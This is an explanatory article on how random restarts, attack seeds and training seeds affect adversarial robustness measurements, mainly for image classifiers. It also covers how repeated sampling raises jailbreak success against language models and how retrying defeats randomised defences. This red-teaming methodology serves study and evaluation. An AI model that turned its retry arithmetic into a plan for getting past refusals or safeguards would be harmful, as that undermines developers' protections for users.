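# Random restarts, training seeds and the reliability of adversarial attack results

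## What does an attack result measure, and where does chance enter?

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a machine-learning model fail. The classic target is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and changes its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network now gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. With language models, the input is text, and the attack is usually a jailbreak, which gets the model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

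Researchers run attacks to measure how vulnerable a model is, and they usually report the result as a percentage. That percentage depends partly on chance, because most attacks start their search from a random point and the model's training started from random initial weights. Running the same experiment twice can therefore give two different percentages.

### The attack as a search

An attack result means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the usual limit on capability is a maximum change to any single pixel, written $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, $\varepsilon$ is commonly set to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps on the brightness scale.

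With the limit fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\delta$ the change to the image and $S$ the set of allowed changes. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less confidence in the correct label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $\delta$ to raise it.

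The standard way to do that is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$, computed at $x^t$, gives for every pixel the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction (plus or minus one), so that every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size. Some pixels may now lie further than $\varepsilon$ from their original values, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ pulls those back to the limit. (Despite the word "descent" in the name, the attacker is climbing: going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.)

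The formula does not specify the starting point $x^0$. Mądry and colleagues drew it uniformly at random from the allowed region around the image. The choice matters because PGD searches only near its current point and can get stuck at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves even though better points may exist elsewhere. The loss surface has many local optima, so a second run from a different start can end somewhere else. A restart is another run of the same attack on the same input from a new random start. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. An attack seed fixes those made during the attack, and a training seed fixes the model's initial weights and the order of its training data.

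Two percentages summarise attack results. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after every attack tried, so a single successful restart removes an input from the count. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack succeeds, under a stated rule for attempts and grading. The name is slightly misleading, because the usual ASR for jailbreaks is the share of attack *goals* met, not the share of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a researcher makes 50 attempts at one harmful request and only one gets through, many studies record that request as a full success.

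### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

If PGD finds an allowed change that makes the network misclassify an image, the network is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the network once. A failed run shows only that one search from one starting point found no such change. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those nobody has tried. Checking every allowed change is generally infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no efficient general solution is known.

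So the robust accuracy that an attack yields is an upper bound on the true value, and more searching can only lower the estimate. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, lowered the figure for the same network to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran one of the four, Square Attack, on that network with 30 random restarts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%.

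A lower bound has to come from a proof. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, state what a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) must establish for a given input $x$:

$$\forall x_0:\ \|x_0 - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max f(x_0) = \arg\max f(x).$$

A verifier tries to prove that the class with the highest score under the network $f$ stays the same for every image $x_0$ that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel. It computes a guaranteed bound on the worst case over the whole region at once, and where that bound is too loose to decide, it splits the region into pieces and tries again. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reduces the number of pieces by as much as 96% on some benchmarks and is part of the verifier that won the field's 2025 competition. Even so, some inputs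 remain undecided, with no successful attack and no proof. True robust accuracy on a test set lies between the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly and the share that survived attack.

Croce and colleagues say that proofs often understate robustness significantly, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. Proofs also take a lot of computation, and Le and Cao used only four-layer networks and 28 by 28 pixel images, partly to make verification easier. A proof also covers only the specific inputs it was computed for, so it gives no guarantee about other inputs.

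A failed search still provides some statistical evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much. Suppose that 520 test prompts draw no harmful response from a language model, and the question is whether the model fails on 1% of such prompts or on 0.5%. This clean result is about 14 times more likely under the lower rate, which is decent evidence for that rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is only 1.3 times more likely under the lower one. A clean result at any sample size provides almost no evidence about whether the model can produce the harmful response *at all*, under any attack, while one reproduced failure nearly settles that question.

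Kaur's arithmetic also holds only if the search works better against a fragile model than against a sound one. It may not for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial inputs still exist. PGD may then fail a thousand times for the same reason, so those failures don't count as independent evidence that the model is sound.

### Six sources of chance, and who can draw again

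Chance enters an attack result through the attack's starting point and the random choices it makes during its search. It also enters through the training of the victim model (the model under attack), any randomness built into a defence, the sampling of a language model's responses, and the grader that decides whether a response counts as a success. How to treat each source of chance depends on who controls it.

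Suppose each run of an attack has an independent 5% chance of succeeding on a certain input. An attacker who gets 20 runs and needs only one success has a 64% chance, since the probability of 20 straight failures is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 60 runs the chance is 95%. The 5% is an average over runs and the 64% is for the best of 20 runs. Both correctly describe the same attack, but the average applies only to an attacker who cannot retry, and the best of many runs applies to one who can retry at will.

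The attacker has full control over **the starting point**. In the usual white-box setting, where the attacker knows everything about the model, restarts run on the attacker's own computer and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The attacker's best result across restarts is therefore the right summary. If the attack succeeds from 1 starting point in 20, the image is vulnerable, and an evaluator who ran PGD once, saw it fail and counted the image as robust has made a mistake.

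The attacker also makes **random choices during the search**. Square Attack, for example, uses no gradients. It proposes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. *Square Attack* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, reports ten runs with different seeds on a robust classifier of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1.4 percentage points, depending on how the threat model measured distance. For the whole AutoAttack package, the preprint version of the benchmark paper *RobustBench* (2020) reports standard deviations below 0.02 points over four seeds.

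It would be easy to conclude from such numbers that restarts are pointless, but a small spread between seeds does not show this by itself. Imagine 1,000 images that each fall in 1 run of 20. Every single run would report a success rate near 5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and yet 20 runs together would break about 640 of the images. The average is stable and the best-of-20 figure is nowhere near it. (The AutoAttack spread is so much smaller than this that few of the images in those tests can have been borderline.)

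**The victim's training** is normally outside the attacker's control. Someone attacking a deployed model faces the one set of weights that its developer happened to produce. Predicting how an attack will fare against a model not yet trained, or judging a training method, requires the average and spread over training seeds. The spread can be large. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of inputs with a robustness proof had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at one perturbation size. A developer could train ten models and keep the most robust, but Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set, and a seed that was lucky on one set of inputs may not be lucky on the next.

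**Randomness in a defence** can benefit an attacker who is able to call for another draw. Some defences add fresh noise to each input before classifying it. Carlini and colleagues accept the noise as a legitimate secret, since the attacker may know its distribution without knowing its value. But the attacker can send the same input again, and the defence then draws new noise. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. If the defended classifier gets an adversarial input right 95% of the time, it gets it right 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. Lucas and colleagues compared a well-known randomised defence with a copy that reused the same noise for every query, and the randomised version was less robust against a persistent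 attacker. If a system locks out a sender after one failed attempt, the average accuracy over noise draws is the right figure again.

**The sampling of responses** follows the same logic. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. A chat user can ask again. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, the number that one published attack drew for each prompt. Someone who plants text in a document that an AI assistant will read once gets only one attempt, so 1% is the relevant success rate for that threat.

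Randomness in **the grader** differs from the other sources of chance because the attacker gains nothing real from a redraw. A harmless response stays harmless however often it is graded. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives an example with ten responses, of which seven are plainly harmful and three are borderline cases that the grader flags half the time. The measured ASR can fall anywhere from 70% to 100% depending only on the grader's random verdicts. This randomness comes from the evaluation, so the evaluator should average it out or remove it. Taking the best of many responses makes the error worse, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has an 18% chance of reporting at least one success among 20 harmless responses.

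Evaluators who use a language model as grader often try to remove chance from the grading by setting the model's temperature, the parameter that controls how random its output is, to zero. This made the ASR perfectly stable under repeated grading with the graders that Monteuuis and colleagues used, but it does not always work. In a pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model at temperature zero compared the quality of two answers to each of 50 prompts. It repeated each comparison ten times with identical inputs, and for 10 of the 50 prompts its verdicts were not all the same. The model was judging quality, not harm, so the figure may not carry over to jailbreak grading, but a temperature of zero does not guarantee that grading the same responses again would give the same ASR.

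## Why does the same attack succeed from one starting point and fail from another?

Once PGD has a starting point, the rest of the run is deterministic, because the gradient at each point determines the next step. So for a given image, network and attack settings, each starting point in the allowed region either leads to a misclassification or doesn't. If the attacker draws the start uniformly from that region, the per-restart success probability, $p$, is the fraction of the region's volume from which the attack succeeds. More restarts raise the chance of success unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

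An attack can fail from a given start because the run climbs to a local optimum where the network still gives the right answer. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that a run can also get stuck in a loop. Each PGD step has a fixed size and the projection keeps returning the image to the boundary of the allowed region, so the run can end up alternating between two boundary points on either side of the best one it could reach. Since the path is deterministic, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues stopped runs early when they detected such loops, which cut the number of steps by up to 96% without changing any result.

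A third kind of failure is a run that stops too early. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, recorded the step at which two of the attacks in AutoAttack found their best result on each of 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 larger photographs. That step varied a lot from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default limit. Extra steps fix this kind of failure, but they don't help a run caught in a loop, which needs a new start or a different step size.

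### Many peaks of nearly equal height

A new start gains more when the peaks of the loss surface differ more in height. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues studied this by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They attacked both ordinary networks and networks that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on attacked images.

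The runs ended in many different places. Two endpoints were about as far apart as two random points in the region would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them, so they were separate peaks. The peaks were almost equally high, though. For each image, the 100,000 final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. The whole cluster was also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

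From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other attack that uses only gradients. They added that much higher isolated peaks might still exist but would be hard to find with gradients.

In their own results, restarts still had some effect. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.2% robust accuracy against one 40-step run and 90.4% against 20 such runs. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Using 20 starts instead of one therefore lowered accuracy by 2.8 or 2.5 points, about twice as much as lengthening the runs did. The effect was modest, and a reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that a few restarts were enough.

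### Ten thousand restarts

A year later, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined a family of defences for which that conclusion was badly wrong. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow had proposed these defences earlier that year and reported strong robustness. The ones that need little computation add a penalty on the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Logit squeezing penalises large scores, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two unrelated images.

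Mosbach and colleagues trained such networks themselves, since no official versions existed, and attacked 1,000 test images in three stages. They first ran PGD with its default settings and a single start. Then they searched for a better step size and number of steps, still with one start. Finally, they kept the better settings and used 10,000 restarts per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the robust accuracy at each stage, in per cent, and how many percentage points of the total drop came from the settings and how many from the restarts.

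| Network | Default settings, one start | Better settings, one start | Better settings, many starts | Drop due to settings | Drop due to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
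| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 0.9 |

(The CIFAR-10 figures are low for every network because Mosbach and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 16/255, twice the usual limit.)

Restarts account for only about half of the fall from 70.6% to 5.0%, though people often cite all of it as a demonstration of what restarts can do. The other half came from replacing 40 small steps with 200 large ones. On MNIST the pixel limit was 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The default step of 2.55 covers a thirtieth of that distance, and the better step of 50 covers about two thirds. The large step probably works because it jumps over small bumps in the loss surface that would stop a run taking small steps.

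The split also depends on the order of the stages. Mosbach and colleagues did not run 10,000 restarts at the default settings, so their results don't show how far restarts alone would have lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy. The 2017 results cover all four combinations of step count and restarts, and the order made almost no difference there, but that network had a much better-behaved loss surface.

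The difference in how much restarts helped is larger when measured as a share of the images that survived the better settings. On the logit-squeezing network, 390 of the 1,000 digits had survived, and restarts broke 340 of them (87%). On the adversarially trained network, 927 had survived, and restarts broke 47 (5%).

Those 47 images still matter in a close comparison. Mosbach and colleagues also tested adversarial logit pairing, which is related to the other two methods but takes more computation. It penalises differences between the scores of an image and its attacked version. On MNIST, adversarial training combined with this method scored 93.8% against an attack with one well-tuned start, while adversarial training alone scored 92.7%. After 10,000 restarts the ranking reversed, with 85.7% for the combination and 88.0% for adversarial training alone, a gap of only 23 images.

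### Inputs that yield only from rare starting points

A rough calculation shows that $p$ must vary enormously between images on the logit-squeezing network, though an average over 1,000 images hides this variation. One well-tuned start broke about 61% of the digits. If every digit had $p = 0.61$, ten starts would leave fewer than one digit in 10,000 unbroken, yet 50 of the 1,000 were still unbroken after 10,000 starts. The attack must therefore succeed from nearly every start on some digits and from very few or none on others.

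Mosbach and colleagues made this visible for the clean-logit-pairing network. For single digits they plotted a histogram of the final loss over 10,000 restarts and marked the value $-\ln(0.1) \approx 2.30$. The mark follows from the definition of the loss. If the network gives the correct class a probability $q$, the loss is $-\ln q$, so a loss above 2.30 means $q < 0.1$. The nine other digits then share more than 0.9 between them, so at least one of them has a probability above 0.1 and beats the correct class. Every restart to the right of the mark is therefore a certain success. (Restarts to the left can succeed too. With 0.4 on the correct digit and 0.5 on a wrong one, the loss is only 0.92.)

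The histograms differ from the narrow clusters of 2017. For some digits, the great majority of restarts ended at a low loss, and the attack succeeded from only a few starting points. An evaluator who tried one start, or even ten, would probably have counted such a digit as robust.

A penalty on logits can produce a surface like this because both low-compute methods calculate it on training images with random noise added, never on images that an attacker has chosen. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by reshaping the loss around the image while leaving the adversarial inputs in place. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss over random two-dimensional slices through the allowed region. For the clean-logit-pairing network, these plots show many local maxima close together. PGD climbs the nearest one and stops there, so it reaches the adversarial inputs from only a small part of the region.

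This is the form of gradient masking that restarts can overcome, because the gradients are misleading from most starting points but useful from a few. In other forms, no starting point gives a useful gradient. For example, the computed gradient can vanish everywhere if a network is so confident that its loss is practically zero across the whole region.

Gradient masking can also come from training on attacked images if the attack is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large limit on pixel changes, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of images which that attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD.

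A bumpy plot is weak evidence by itself, though. Mosbach and colleagues found a local maximum at the original image for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on otherwise clean images, but that network still classified 88.9% of the digits correctly after 10,000 restarts.

### Why both findings can be right

The two experiments used different networks. Mądry and colleagues studied ordinary and adversarially trained networks, neither of which had a penalty that distorts the loss surface. Their observation about clustered losses can be accurate for those networks but not hold for networks trained with logit squeezing.

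This does not explain everything, because restarts also broke 47 digits on the adversarially trained network. One reason is that loss varies continuously, while success depends on crossing a threshold. If all the loss peaks around an image have nearly the same height, and that height is close to the point where the network changes its answer, some starts will end just above the threshold and others just below. Restarts can therefore turn a failed attack into a successful one even when they barely increase the loss.

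The number of images also matters. Five images per dataset can show typical behavior but easily miss uncommon cases. If 4.7% of images require restarts before the attack succeeds, five randomly chosen images will include none of them 79% of the time. Running 100,000 restarts per image doesn't help here, because the restarts all use the same five images.

Adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking either, at least on MNIST. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) attacked adversarially trained digit classifiers with 100-step PGD and with the gradient-free Square Attack. PGD caused errors on 10.9% of the digits and Square Attack on 19.6%. A gradient-free attack should not beat PGD by so much unless the gradients are misleading. On CIFAR-10, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected (55.0% errors against 50.6% for one of their networks).

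Mosbach and colleagues' restart results follow the same pattern. Restarts lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 4.7 points on MNIST and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the MNIST attack used a hundred times as many restarts and Liu and colleagues allowed larger changes to the MNIST images. Still, it suggests that MNIST results overstate how much restarts matter for adversarially trained networks in general.

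### A thousand restarts on a robust CIFAR-10 network

One larger test used colour photographs. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a much larger image collection and then on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% against PGD with 20 steps and 57.2% with 100 steps, so the extra steps barely helped the attack. Marius Mosbach then independently tested the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and measured a robust accuracy of 52.9%.

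Restarts may not account for the whole drop of 4.3 points. Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 test images, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no one-start figure for those images. An accuracy near 53% on 1,000 randomly drawn images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the subset may by chance have been a little harder than average.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, later ran AutoAttack on the same network and got 55.30%. Counting an image as broken if any of nine different attacks succeeded lowered this only to 55.28%. The 52.9% is about one and a half standard errors below that. The gap could be due to chance in which images were in the subset, or the 1,000 restarts could have found failures the nine attacks missed. A true effect of between two and four points would fit all of these numbers. Even at 52.9%, the network is about seven points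 above the 45.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues list for adversarial training without the extra data, although that older figure came from a much weaker attack.

Wu and colleagues also repeated their evaluations three times, and the results barely changed. For PGD on eight robust CIFAR-10 networks, they report variances between 0.02 and 0.04. If the figures really are variances, the largest corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If they are standard deviations, which such tables commonly report, the spread was even smaller.

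Such stability does little to rule out inputs with a small $p$, because accuracy can be steady across single runs and still drop much lower over many restarts. If 16% of the images in a 10,000-image test set could each be broken from only one start in 100, the number broken in a single run would still typically vary by only about 4, or 0.04 points. Only restarts can reveal such a group, and Mosbach's test makes one this large very unlikely on the pretrained network. About 160 of the 1,000 images in the subset would have belonged to it, and 1,000 restarts would have broken nearly all of them, lowering accuracy by about 16 points instead of 4.3.

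### Whether the picture still holds

Recent results for adversarially trained image classifiers, like the milder of the earlier results, suggest that restarts make little difference. *MemLoss* (2025), which introduces a variant of adversarial training, reports that extra steps and restarts lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network only slightly. Doldo and colleagues note that fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the full result from AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their version of PGD starts at the unaltered image and has no random restarts. If one start gets that close, restarts would probably find few additional successful attacks on those networks, unless AutoAttack misses the same images.

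Restarts have a more visible effect on models without adversarial training. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, compared standard image transformers with a newer design that subtracts one attention pattern from another to cancel noise. Three random starts per image raised the attack success rate on all of their main datasets. Some of that rise is automatic, because their original figures were averages over runs and the best of three runs can't be worse than the average. With restarts, the newer design was still more fragile at small perturbations, so their main comparison did not depend on a lucky start.

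*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) repeats the 2017 claim about PGD as a universal gradient attack as background, but its own experiment is a reason to use that claim with care. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified clothing pictures for each of several small networks. Average loss curves and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked much alike across adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated these networks better. Little can therefore be inferred about a network's robustness from a loss curve that rises smoothly to a plateau.

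Developers of defences now also use restarts to test for gradient masking. *MemLoss* takes the small effect of extra restarts as a sign that its network does not mask gradients. But a small drop in accuracy can mean either that the attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples or that every start fails in the same way. A large drop, as with logit squeezing, does show that single runs were getting stuck.

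Other checks can tell these cases apart. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) goes through three warning signs: robustness that does not fall when the attacker may make larger changes, a one-step attack that beats multi-step attacks, and robustness that relies on random gradients. The first sign exposed a problem in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read voting ballots. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so robust accuracy should be zero. Yet on one type of network, no multi-step attack using the standard loss reduced accuracy to zero, and one left 16% of the images in one dataset correctly classified.

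## How many restarts are enough?

The number of restarts needed depends on the per-restart success probability $p$, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance. The arithmetic is simplest for a single input with a known $p$.

All $R$ restarts fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^R.$$

For a 95% chance of success, set $(1-p)^R$ to 0.05 and solve for $R$:

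$$R = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

This rounds up to 29 restarts for $p=0.1$, 299 for $p=0.01$ and 2,995 for $p=0.001$. For small $p$ the number is close to $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Researchers in optimisation use the same formula to decide how many times to rerun a search. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) reviews a version that A. Corominas published in 2023, which also gives 299 restarts at a threshold of 0.01.

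The formula assumes that the restarts are independent. PGD with random starts satisfies this unless the script resets its seed before every run, which makes all $R$ restarts identical.

In practice the evaluator knows $R$ and wants to learn about $p$. If $R$ restarts have all failed, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is

$$1-0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}.$$

The 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is 13.9% after 20 failures, 3.0% after 100 and 0.03% after 10,000. If $p$ were larger than the bound, the chance of $R$ failures in a row would be less than 5%. The probability that $p$ lies below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on which values of $p$ were plausible beforehand.

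The bound is also easy to misuse on a whole test set. Suppose 1,000 images all have $p=0.03$. About 48 of them will survive 100 restarts by luck, and the bound for each will be 2.95%, slightly below the true 3%. The bound is wrong for at most 5% of all inputs on average, but it can be wrong only for survivors, so the 5% limit does not hold for an evaluator who looks only at them.

### When inputs differ

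On a real test set, each input has its own $p$. The share that survives $R$ restarts is the average of $(1-p)^R$ over the inputs, which can be far larger than the value the formula gives for the average $p$. Suppose half of the images have $p=0.2$ and the attack cannot break the other half. The average $p$ is 0.1, for which the single-input formula predicts 95% success after 29 restarts. The attack breaks just under 50% of the images, and more restarts can't raise this above 50%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, gives the general reason. By Jensen's inequality, using the mean success probability can overstate the average success over repeated attempts when the cases differ.

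Going further requires an assumption about how $p$ varies. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. A small $a$ puts many inputs near $p=0$, and a small $b$ puts many near $p=1$. Multiplying this density by $(1-p)^R$ just changes the exponent $b-1$ to $b+R-1$, so the average has an exact formula:

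$$S(R)=\frac{B(a,\,b+R)}{B(a,b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,R^{-a}.$$

Here $S(R)$ is the expected share of inputs that survive $R$ restarts. $B$ is the beta function, which normalises the density, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation holds for large $R$. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used this model to explain why the failure rate of language models falls as a power of the number of attempts.

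With $a=0.3$ and $b=1$, about half of the inputs have $p$ above 0.1, but a quarter have $p$ below 0.01 and an eighth have $p$ below 0.001. After one restart, 77% of the inputs survive, compared with 22.5% after 100 restarts and 5.7% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in restarts roughly halves the number of survivors. The mean of $p$ is 0.23, and the single-input formula with that value gives fewer than one survivor in a billion after 100 restarts.

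The surviving share declines slowly, even though any one input's chance of surviving falls exponentially, because the inputs that remain are increasingly hard to break. After $R$ restarts, the attack has broken nearly all inputs with $p$ well above $1/R$, while nearly all with $p$ well below $1/R$ remain. The surviving share therefore tracks the share of inputs with $p<1/R$, which in this example is exactly $R^{-0.3}$.

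Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this connection does not depend on the Beta distribution. If the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{a-1}$, the surviving share falls as $R^{-a}$ for large $R$, and under mild conditions the converse also holds. They also checked the result on recorded jailbreak attempts against several language models with 159 harmful prompts. The decline was exponential for each individual prompt, but the average over prompts followed a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law would allow. Every prompt had succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the curve.

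For image classifiers, Mosbach and colleagues measured a fall from 39.0% to 5.0% over 10,000 restarts. This corresponds to an average exponent of about 0.22, though two points aren't enough to tell whether the decline followed a power law in between.

### Robust inputs or very hard ones?

Under a Beta distribution no input has $p$ exactly equal to zero, so enough restarts would eventually break everything. A real test set may include inputs that the attack cannot break from any start. If these make up a share $\pi$, the surviving share becomes

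$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,S(R),$$

which levels off at $\pi$. An evaluator might hope to read $\pi$ off a plot of robust accuracy against restarts, at the height where the curve goes flat.

A flat stretch is poor evidence for this. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images have $p=0.2$ and the other 200 have $p=0.00001$. The 800 are almost certainly all broken by restart 100. Over the next 900 restarts the attack breaks about two of the other 200, so robust accuracy stays near 20% and the curve looks flat. A million restarts would almost certainly break all 200. The plot up to 1,000 restarts would look practically the same if the 200 had $p=0$, but true robustness to this attack would then be 20% instead of zero.

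If none of the 200 images were broken in those 900 restarts, the line would be flat, but every image could still be breakable. The evaluator would have 180,000 failed runs, and the 95% upper bound on the images' average $p$ would be $3/180{,}000$, or 1 in 60,000, which is still above zero.

The problem remains when the curve is visibly falling. The table compares two imaginary test sets. In the first, $p$ follows the Beta distribution above, with $a=0.3$ and $b=1$. In the second, 10% of the inputs have $p=0$ and the rest follow a Beta distribution with $a=0.426$ and $b=1.236$, values chosen so that the two curves meet at 1 and 100 restarts.

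| Restarts | Surviving share, no input with $p=0$ | Surviving share, 10% of inputs with $p=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 10.2% |

The two curves stay within two percentage points of each other up to 100 restarts. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points in that range, so an evaluator who stops at 100 restarts would have trouble telling which of the two test sets they had. By 10,000 restarts, one test set has twice as many survivors as the other.

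In a Bayesian calculation, how strongly failed restarts support $p=0$ depends on the assumed distribution of nonzero $p$. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that an image has $p=0$, and 100 restarts then fail. If the evaluator considers all nonzero values of $p$ equally likely, the odds rise to 101 to 1. If nonzero values follow the Beta distribution with $a=0.3$ and $b=1$, the same 100 failures raise the odds to only 4.4 to 1, and 10,000 failures raise them to about 18 to 1. Most of the apparent certainty in the first case comes from assuming that very small values of $p$ are rare.

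Even $p=0$ would apply only to this attack with these settings. Nehzati and Cussen (2026), in *Inference From Random Restarts*, point out that a search procedure can have possible end points that random starts reach with probability zero. PGD would never find such an adversarial example, but a different attack might find it at once.

### Estimating the curve from recorded runs

An evaluator who has recorded many runs per input can estimate success at any smaller number of restarts without running anything new. If an input had $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in $R$ restarts is

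$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{R}}{\binom{n}{R}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $R$ runs picked at random from the $n$ recorded ones all failed. The estimate is unbiased because $R$ runs picked this way are $R$ independent restarts. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 for language models that write code, where the quantity it estimates is called pass@k.

Suppose 2 of 20 runs succeeded on an image, and the evaluator wants the success rate for 5 restarts. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them include neither success, so the unbiased estimate is $1-8{,}568/15{,}504$, or 44.7%. Plugging the observed rate of 10% into the single-input formula gives 41.0%. This method underestimates the success rate on average, again because of Jensen's inequality, with the variation now coming from the error in the estimated $p$. Averaging the unbiased estimate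 over all inputs gives the attack success rate for 5 restarts on the whole test set.

The formula requires the evaluator to keep attacking an input after the first success. Otherwise $c$ is never more than 1, and the number of runs depends on when the success came. The extra runs take computing time and don't lower robust accuracy, so an evaluator who only wants to find the lowest accuracy will reasonably skip them.

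The estimate also gets noisier as the number of restarts approaches the number of recorded runs. For an input with $p=0.01$ and 100 recorded runs, the estimated success rate for one restart has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. For 100 restarts, the standard deviation is 48 points, because the estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise, but the right-hand end of a restart curve is still its least reliable part.

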